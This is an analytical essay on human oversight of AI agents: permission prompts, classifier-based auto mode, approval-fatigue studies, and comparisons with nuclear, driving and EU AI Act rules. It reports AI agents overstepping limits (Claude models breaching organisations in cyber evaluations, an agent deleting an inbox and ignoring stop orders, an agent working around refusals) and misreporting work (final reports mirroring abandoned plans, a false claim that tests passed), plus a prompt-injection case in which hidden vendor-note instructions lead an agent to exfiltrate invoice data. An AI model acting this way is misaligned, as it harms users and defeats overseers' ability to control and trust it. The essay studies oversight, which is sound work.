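Language models can draft the rules, with uneven results. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to write AgentSpec rules. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code but prevented only five of eight traffic violations, whereas the handwritten rules had prevented all eight. Some of the drafts were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids dangerously, the model banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant. Current models would probably do better, but a stronger model still can't infer what a company wants from an instruction that leaves it out.

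Letting a model revise the rules during a task creates a further weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that writing Progent's policies by hand is error-prone, and that updating them automatically depends on the model to filter out malicious instructions. Progent's solver partly answers the second criticism, because no new permission can take effect unless a person or a setting approves it, but the solver can't check whether the approval is wise.

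The best reply for supporters of enforcement is that most teams need to write very few rules themselves. In March, auto mode came with more than twenty rules to block actions that destroy data, weaken security or change other people's work, and Anthropic has since added many more. A specialist at the vendor can think through a rule once, and thousands of teams can use it. A single rule can also prevent many hazards. One AgentSpec rule about where a robot may pour liquid prevented 96 different ones in the tests.

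Defaults work best for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as irreversible deletion, but they can't include facts specific to one company. Auto mode initially trusted only the agent's working repository by default, so a company had to list its own servers and storage before the classifier could distinguish an internal upload from a leak. Listing them takes a few lines of configuration, which is far less work than having a panel discuss every function, but someone still has to know to do it.

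### Boundaries that weren't there

A team can also make the right decision, write it down and fail to put it into effect. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In August, Anthropic identified a fourth incident. Each test was supposed to be a closed simulation.

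Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The same partner had built all four tests. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to a misunderstanding with that partner. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so the network boundary mattered even more.

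In the report's terms, this was compliance on paper. The instructions said that the agents had no internet access, but the network allowed it. The people running the tests believed the boundary was in place, and nobody had skipped the decision or switched the boundary off in a hurry.

Such a mistake can stay hidden for months. The fourth incident happened in January and was discovered seven months later. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found that only six of those runs were involved, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. That search left out some transcripts that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Enforcement software at least left records to search, which power plant designers often didn't.

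In a separate case that summer, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so checking the network settings would not have revealed a mistake.

The remedy for misconfiguration is to test the boundary as well as specify it. Before each run, software can attempt a forbidden connection and stop the run if the connection succeeds. Developers can also design products not to start without their protection. By default, Claude Code still runs if its sandbox is missing. Anthropic provides a setting that prevents this, intended for organisations that rely on the sandbox for security, but an administrator has to know about the setting and turn it on.

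### The kinds of bypass that remain

Enforcement in software is most useful for preventing schemes from existing only on paper. When the software runs the same rule that people read, the written rule can't differ from the enforced one. Practice can still differ from the written rule when a company keeps its policy in one document and its settings somewhere else, or when some actions never reach the check. For example, Progent's simplest installation doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

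Schemes that nobody carries out become less common, because the software applies a default when a team hasn't chosen. A team that has never discussed what an agent may delete gets the vendor's setting. That setting is a real allocation, but the vendor chose it without knowing which of the team's branches matter. The nuclear procedure tried to gather that kind of local knowledge from its panel.

Whether enforcement gets switched off depends largely on who controls the settings. Administrators can disable the modes that skip approval in both Claude Code and CoCo, and Claude Code's deny rules still apply when a user chooses such a mode. Software can make a rule hard to ignore, but developers who administer their own machines can remove it. By Anthropic's count in mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

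Auto mode complicates the idea of bypass because it enforces one allocation of approval by replacing another. A person used to approve each consequential action. Now a model usually does, and the person hears about it only when something goes wrong repeatedly. This can count as a success for someone who wants every risky action checked, but not for someone who wants a human to answer for those actions, unless the team adds ask rules, which still force a prompt in auto mode. How much human control is lost depends on how carefully people were reading the requests before.

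## Whether people keep checking once an agent must ask permission

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and in August that they accept 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts, but it looks bad for any scheme that relies on approval, because a human checkpoint protects nobody if the person always says yes.

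### Approval rates and changed settings

Suppose five requests in every 1,000 are dangerous. A user who reads them all and refuses only those five will approve 99.5%, and a user who reads none will approve 100%. So the low rejection rates that IMDA treats as a warning sign can come from careful users as well as from users who have stopped checking.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic. They evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve. This doesn't mean they ought to refuse 39% of commands, because a plan contains many choices that a user may dislike, and a rejection may only be a request for a different design.

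Settings are better evidence, because a user who changes them has decided to stop the questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Such a rule can be sensible function allocation, for example if it covers only a code formatter. But Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command, and another 43% who allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every command, since an agent can write a Python script that deletes files.

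Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, which is the clearest evidence so far of people switching a scheme off in practice. These figures predate 14 August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so newer users' habits may differ.

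The same behaviour turns up in complaints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the files. People rarely report uneventful sessions, so these counts can't show how often skipping the prompts leads to harm.

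Programmers describe themselves as more careful than you would expect from the approval rate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

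### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An experimenter can get around the problem with approval rates by planting a request that anyone paying attention should refuse. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

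The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that the testers rarely caught what the software missed. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Using both checks together would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

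Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue predicts a decline like this. But unless the vendor placed these commands at random, part of the decline may be because testers who get through 50 prompts are people who click quickly anyway.

How few dangerous commands testers caught at the start matters more than the later decline. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, and fatigue during the session can't explain that. If the only change is to send fewer prompts, we should expect these testers to catch at most about 17% of dangerous commands.

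Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The dangerous commands were also obvious ones, which a classifier should catch easily. The March version had missed 17% of real cases of overreach. And the comparison leaves out how often each side would have stopped a harmless command. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still too large for these problems to reverse.

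The 13.6% is probably too low for engineers working on their own systems, though nobody has measured the figure for them. The testers had nothing to lose, while a programmer whose own database is at risk may read the word "delete" more carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Planting only one command per person kept the testers from becoming suspicious, but it also means the experiment can't tell whether one tester in seven is reliably careful or every tester is careful about one time in seven. A company could find the reliably careful people and send them the important approvals, but if every tester is equally careful, it would gain nothing by choosing among reviewers. Planting several commands per person over a period of weeks would show which is true.

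Willison, who had earlier criticised auto mode as unpredictable, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He also pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that did harm at least as severe as damage to a production system, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher under manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

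Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when harm is equally common in both modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of which contain serious harm. If the pipeline flags 200 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares will be 6% and 2.4%. This could happen if, for example, blocked attempts made auto mode sessions more likely to be flagged.

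Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may involve riskier work. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if cautious people prefer manual approval. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

### What independent studies found

Independent researchers have found higher detection rates than Anthropic did, but the rates were still poor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

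Participants may have wanted some of the overreach they approved. Of the 34, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but useful to a traveller. Only 12 let it read private messages. Approval in this study therefore depended partly on personal preference, whereas nobody would want the commands that Anthropic planted.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it would break the user's rule. Each of 80 volunteers judged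 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary permission prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.

People also often miss defects when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six small Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal, and the instructions warned that passing those checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

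| Study | Reviewers | How common the problems were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 adults outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

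Reviewers did worst where problems were rarest. The four studies differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence, but older research gives a reason to expect it.

### Vigilance, rare targets and habituation

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people spend two hours looking at a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the double jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment resembles it.

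Rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport screeners search luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up searching sooner.

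Dangerous actions by agents are probably rare in this sense. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 355,942 actions from 5,851 real coding sessions and found that 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. Users will have wanted many of these actions, so unwanted ones are rarer still. But routine actions often need no approval, so dangerous actions may make up a somewhat larger share of the prompts a person sees.

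People get worse at monitoring a reliable machine when they have other work to do. In 1993 Parasuraman, who later helped devise the four-stage model of automation, ran a flight simulation with two colleagues in which an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants who also had other tasks missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught failures well in both conditions. A programmer who approves an agent's requests while writing something else, or who looks at another screen until the agent finishes, is in the same position as the participants with other tasks.

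Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that a visible failure keeps people alert only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed another task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the placement of particular tasks explains part of the difference, though the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

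This research implies that approval will become less reliable as agents improve. If an agent overreaches half as often, its user gets half as many reminders to pay attention and will probably miss a larger share of the remaining overreaches. Total harm can still fall, because there are fewer overreaches to catch.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It affects some security warnings more than others. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of how people responded to millions of browser warnings. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked past a quarter or less of the warnings about malicious sites. The two browsers had different users as well as different designs, so the gap between them may not be due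 to design alone. Still, the study shows that people heed some warnings even after years of seeing them.

Most approval prompts for agents resemble the worse kind of warning. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed the products in use and found that the most common prompt is a raw command on a single line, which tells the user little. That may explain much of the low starting point in Anthropic's experiment, because people who can't tell what a command would do won't catch a dangerous one, even when they're fresh.

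### From approving steps to monitoring

Users who stop approving each action beforehand may still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggested in February 2026 that Claude Code users make this change as they gain experience. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

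Developers' own accounts fit this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identified four forms of oversight in interviews with developers: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 50.5% said they set limits beforehand. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

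The rise in interruptions is limited evidence that experienced users check the agent more closely. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, but a user who has turned on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Some of the extra interruptions therefore replace refusals and don't reflect closer checking. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steered beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked the agent will have stopped using it.

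Most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention to the work, but the figures don't show whether they would have noticed an unauthorised upload.

Experience with agents may not make people better at monitoring them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, it made no measurable difference to how many hidden defects people resolved, but knowledge of Python did. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Skill in the subject and time seem to matter more than practice at delegating.

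The displays and reports that people monitor are also poor records of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three user studies that people missed errors with the usual display, which lists and summarises the agent's steps. Full lists are too long to read, and summaries can hide the error. The final report leaves out even more. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, it mentioned about one action in eleven. Some reports were also wrong, including one that stated that all tests had passed when the log showed that the agent had never run any.

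Monitoring also depends on having time to react. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. A person watching closely can correct an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong design, but can't interrupt a deletion that finishes in a second.

So the shift to monitoring is probably real. Monitoring suits work where mistakes develop slowly or can be undone, which includes much of programming, because people can test the result and restore earlier versions. Monitoring doesn't replace a stop before an irreversible action. Anthropic also doubts that the pattern will transfer easily to fields where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

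### Whether fewer, weightier checkpoints would hold

If people can't give full attention to every request, the obvious remedy is to ask them less often and about more important things. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that human attention should be concentrated before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports asking less often with a formal model. In the model, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a policy that sends every action to a person can be less safe than one that sends only some actions. The result was not drawn from observing people, and it depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

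According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the vendors Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The alternatives it lists include reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions.

If agents needed permission only for irreversible actions, they could ask very rarely. The sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich averaged about 61 actions each, and 1,148 actions in total matched the study's patterns for irreversible actions, or roughly one for every five sessions. A realistic list would also cover deployments, payments and messages to outsiders, but it would still produce far fewer prompts than requiring approval for every command.

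Asking less often isn't enough by itself, though. In one condition of Yan's study, a model approved the safest actions and passed the rest to the participant. This cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and kept all seven cases of overreach. Yet participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who were asked about every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anybody, so asking less often could still help over a long day. But the result is consistent with the low starting point in Anthropic's experiment, which also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

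Better information seems to help more. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people the same requests with increasing amounts of support:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
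| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer then only has to compare this with the instruction to send totals. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. It is uncertain whether organising them helped further, because the plausible range for the adjusted difference included no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with the full log and the same number with the organised version.

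The times in the last column show why checkpoints must be few if people are to consider each one carefully. Sixty decisions at 33 seconds each would take more than half an hour per session, which hardly anyone would tolerate, while one such decision every few sessions adds almost no time.

Plan approval is another candidate for a weighty checkpoint, since users already reject so many plans. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than the work it had done. A user who approves a plan and then reads only the report could easily believe that the agent had followed the plan.

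Checkpoints in the middle of a task can catch such departures earlier. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared them with confirmation only at the end, and Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checkpoints. However, six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants who checked had far more errors to find than people do in ordinary work. People might like these checkpoints less if they almost never found anything.

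Users may be the wrong people to decide which checkpoints to keep. Yan let a third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent prompted them. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw. This group blocked less overreach than either of the others, although Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended. People seem to ask for more checkpoints than they can use well, so a vendor or an administrator will probably have to choose which ones to keep.

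An important checkpoint also has to cover the result, not just one way of reaching it. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but carried on, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

Nobody has yet tested a small set of well-designed checkpoints over months of real work, with dangerous requests as rare as they normally are. Existing studies suggest that such checkpoints would do better than constant prompts but still fail often. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the most helpful display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had the advantage that half of all requests were unsafe.

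For the branch clean-up, that favours a single detailed prompt about the unmerged branches. The programmer would rarely see such a prompt and could answer it sensibly. They will still sometimes approve the wrong deletion, so the team should also keep deleted branches recoverable until the colleague is back from leave.

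## Whether regulation produces real allocation decisions or paperwork

If users can't be relied on to keep checking, a regulator could require companies to decide in advance what a machine may do alone, and could reject products where that decision is bad. But companies might write the required document and nobody might use it. Rules alone did little in the US military procurement that Price and Pulliam studied. Nuclear power is a better test because its regulator reads the allocation decisions and publishes its findings.

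### What a nuclear applicant submits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews human factors work using a guide called NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012. An applicant can submit a finished function allocation, or submit a plan for producing one and send the results later. The results must list the plant's safety functions, who or what performs each one, and the technical reason for each allocation.

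Reviewers check the submission against nine criteria, one of which applies only to changes at existing plants. The main requirements are:

- The applicant follows a structured, documented method and repeats it as the design changes, until the plant closes.
- The applicant breaks each high-level function down into equipment and human actions, and identifies how operators will know that the function is needed, working or finished.
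- Each function has a level of automation, from manual to fully automatic, and a reason for that level.
- The allocation includes the work of monitoring automatic systems and taking over from them.
- The applicant adds up everything given to people and considers whether it makes a workable job.

The last requirement addresses the problem of leftover tasks that critics raised about the Fitts list.

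Reviewers accept many kinds of reason for an allocation. An applicant may assign a function to a machine because it needs a response within seconds, or to a person because it needs judgment or because operators would otherwise be bored or lose track of the plant. Cost and past experience are also accepted reasons, so an applicant may keep an allocation because it worked in an earlier plant. This is close to what Pulliam and colleagues complained about, the habit of copying the last plant's controls, except that the applicant now has to notice the copying and justify it.

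None of the criteria gives a formula for the right allocation. A reviewer can easily reject an allocation that has no reason behind it, but it is much harder to show that a reasoned one is wrong.

### NuScale's control room

*Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's 2020 safety evaluation of NuScale's reactor design, gives an example of the process. NuScale wanted six licensed operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room. The ordinary staffing rule didn't cover control rooms with more than two reactors, and the plan relied on more automation than other US plants use.

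NuScale's experts used eight criteria to choose a level of automation for each function. They recorded each choice in a database, with the reasons for it and the operator's remaining role. Where a machine did the work, that role was typically to monitor it and take over if it failed. In June 2018 NRC staff audited the database and found that the entries they sampled were complete and matched NuScale's written report.

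The staff also asked how a future plant owner would keep the allocation up to date. NuScale answered that it would be revised whenever someone proposed a change to the plant, not at fixed intervals, and the staff accepted this. An interim version of NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* notes that the whole human factors review at one stage had 23 open items, all of which NuScale addressed by submitting information. It is unclear from this how many of them, if any, changed the design.

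The simulator tests were more demanding, because trained crews had to deal with emergencies on several reactors at once. NRC staff watched one of the two weeks of staffing tests and two of the seven weeks of final validation. In the staffing tests they watched, the crews completed every task and their workload looked manageable. The final validation revealed some design problems, but none led to significant operating errors. NuScale's procedures required it to resolve, during the NRC's review, any problem that could affect plant safety.

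It is hard to tell whether the review changed the allocation. The chapter's summary describes the staff accepting NuScale's high level of automation, and mentions no function that the staff made the company reassign. But NuScale knew the criteria before it applied, so the prospect of review may have influenced the design before any reviewer saw it. NuScale would probably have automated anyway, though, because a small crew is cheaper.

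The review had a clearer effect on the evidence. NuScale wanted a smaller crew than the ordinary rule allowed, so it had to show that the crew could cope. Without that requirement, it might have run fewer tests or kept the results to itself. The tests show that NuScale's allocation is workable, but not that it is better than another one, because nobody tested crews on the same scenarios with the functions divided differently.

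### Approving the method before the result

NuScale's newer design, the US460, has up to six reactors and a minimum control room crew of three. This time NuScale submitted only a plan for the allocation, which builds on the database from the earlier design. NRC staff looked at parts of the database and approved the method in their *Human Factors Engineering* evaluation of the US460. The final results are due before anyone loads fuel, and staff "may review" them, according to the evaluation.

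A final allocation could therefore go into service without a reviewer having read it. The simulator test is harder to avoid. A plant licensed this way can't operate until the Commission finds that it has met its acceptance criteria, and one criterion is that crews pass every test scenario, either the first time or after the company fixes whatever went wrong. If the NRC has to cut back somewhere, it makes sense to read fewer documents and keep the test, because a crew that can't cope in the simulator is better evidence of a bad allocation than a weak paragraph in a report.

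### The research behind the rules

The NRC's guidance on allocation still rests mainly on a literature review from 1983. Four decades of criticism and new methods have followed, so Dickerson and colleagues at the NRC looked for anything that would justify an update. Their review, published on 31 December 2025, began with 8,729 sources. Screening by title left 2,088, and by abstract 638. After reading the full texts and following up reference lists, they ended with 123.

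More than 39% of the 123 methods were purely qualitative, meaning that they described possible allocations without measuring anything. Nearly 25% were quantitative, and most of the others mixed the two. Quantitative methods first appeared about five years after qualitative ones but did not reliably become more common over time. Dickerson and colleagues don't consider either kind better in general. The scarcity of measurement still matters to a regulator, because a reviewer with a descriptive method can confirm that an applicant thought about an allocation but can't calculate whether it is any good.

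The shares describe published research more than industrial practice. Company reports are hard to obtain. The team also didn't screen the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 sources, and relied on reference lists to find any it had missed.

A more serious problem for AI is that the guidance suits fixed allocations. Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people involved, and these favoured dynamic allocation. But an earlier evaluation cited in the review found that the NRC's guidance was inadequate for some features of dynamic allocation, including what triggers a change in allocation and how the operator's role shifts. An AI agent that decides when to consult its user raises both issues every few minutes.

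### Part 53

In October 2024 the NRC proposed to legally require function allocation from applicants using a new licensing route, Part 53. Function allocation had previously been guidance on how to meet a broader rule that a control room must reflect "state-of-the-art human factor principles".

The final rule kept the duty to allocate safety functions. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the online text of the regulation, requires an applicant to provide an allocation describing how people, automation or the plant's physical safety features will carry out each safety function. Those features include equipment that cools the reactor by natural circulation, and fuel that slows the nuclear reaction as the fuel heats up. eCFR's *Design requirements* adds that the applicant must use the allocation in designing the plant, so an allocation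 written afterwards wouldn't comply.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, objected that writing particular human factors methods into the regulation would stop companies from keeping up with the state of the art. Another commenter wanted the allocation requirement deleted because the older rules had no equivalent. NRC (2026) rejected both objections in its response to comments, but agreed to drop a requirement to state how many support staff a plant would have.

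The older rules fix a minimum number of operators, whereas Part 53 lets each applicant propose its own staffing plan, which the NRC must approve. The NRC kept the duty because it can't judge whether, say, three operators are enough unless it knows what they have to do. It therefore needs the allocation to make a decision, and that need probably does more than the wording of the duty to keep the allocation from becoming a formality. In the military projects that Price and Pulliam studied, it isn't clear that anyone needed the allocation for anything.

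Still, Part 53 may lead to less scrutiny overall. The NRC announced it as a way to make licensing faster, simpler and cheaper, and expects to do little extra human factors review for reactors that stay safe without operators' help. It is also optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, so a company that dislikes the allocation duty can apply under the older rules. Part 53 took effect only on 29 April 2026, and no plant licensed under it will have an operating record for years.

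### Levels of driving automation in law

Car regulators instead built rules around an existing scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its six levels of driving automation in 2014. The legally important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals.

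The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted the SAE levels in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles. Since 2021 it has also ordered companies to report crashes that happen while a level 2 or higher system is on, or shortly after it turns off. For levels 3 to 5, companies must also report some less serious crashes that they wouldn't have to report for level 2.

California went further and required companies to get a permit before testing cars of level 3 or above on public roads, and to report how often the automation disengaged. Tesla told state officials in late 2020 that its city-driving feature was level 2, which exempted it from those requirements. This was consistent with SAE's definitions, which set the level by what the manufacturer intends the driver to do. But it meant a company could avoid the stricter rules by making its customers responsible for supervising the car, whether or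 not they did it well.

Many drivers don't seem to understand their duty to supervise. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three level 2 driver-assistance systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups had the same legal duty to supervise, so the differences must come from something else, such as system design, marketing or the kind of people who buy each car. The survey can't show how much worse drivers would behave without the duty, because every user had it.

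Evidence from the road did lead to a change in one product. After investigating crashes involving Autopilot, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and added more warnings through a software update. The following April, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because cars that already had it had crashed. The recall did not change Autopilot's level 2 classification. NHTSA got the change by examining what drivers did and having the power to force a recall.

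Later laws rely less on the scale. A United Nations regulation adopted in 2020 covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, request a takeover when needed, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. This is a real allocation because it specifies who does what even when the driver fails. An approval authority must also test the system before the manufacturer can sell it in countries that apply the regulation.

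Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 classifies cars by whether they can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them, not by SAE level. If a car can, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a government-authorised company takes on responsibility. A manufacturer can't claim that a car drives itself while keeping the customer legally responsible for the driving. The main parts of the Act aren't yet in force, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

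### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The most important law on human control of AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or that banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

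- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Nearly all of this is about what the person must be able to do, not about which actions need a person. If a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications, Article 14 requires that an employee can override a refusal, but not that an employee looks at each refusal before the customer receives it. Oversight is supposed to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, but the Act doesn't define levels of autonomy or attach particular checkpoints to them, so the provider has to work that out.

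Article 14 requires human confirmation before action in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Even this requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

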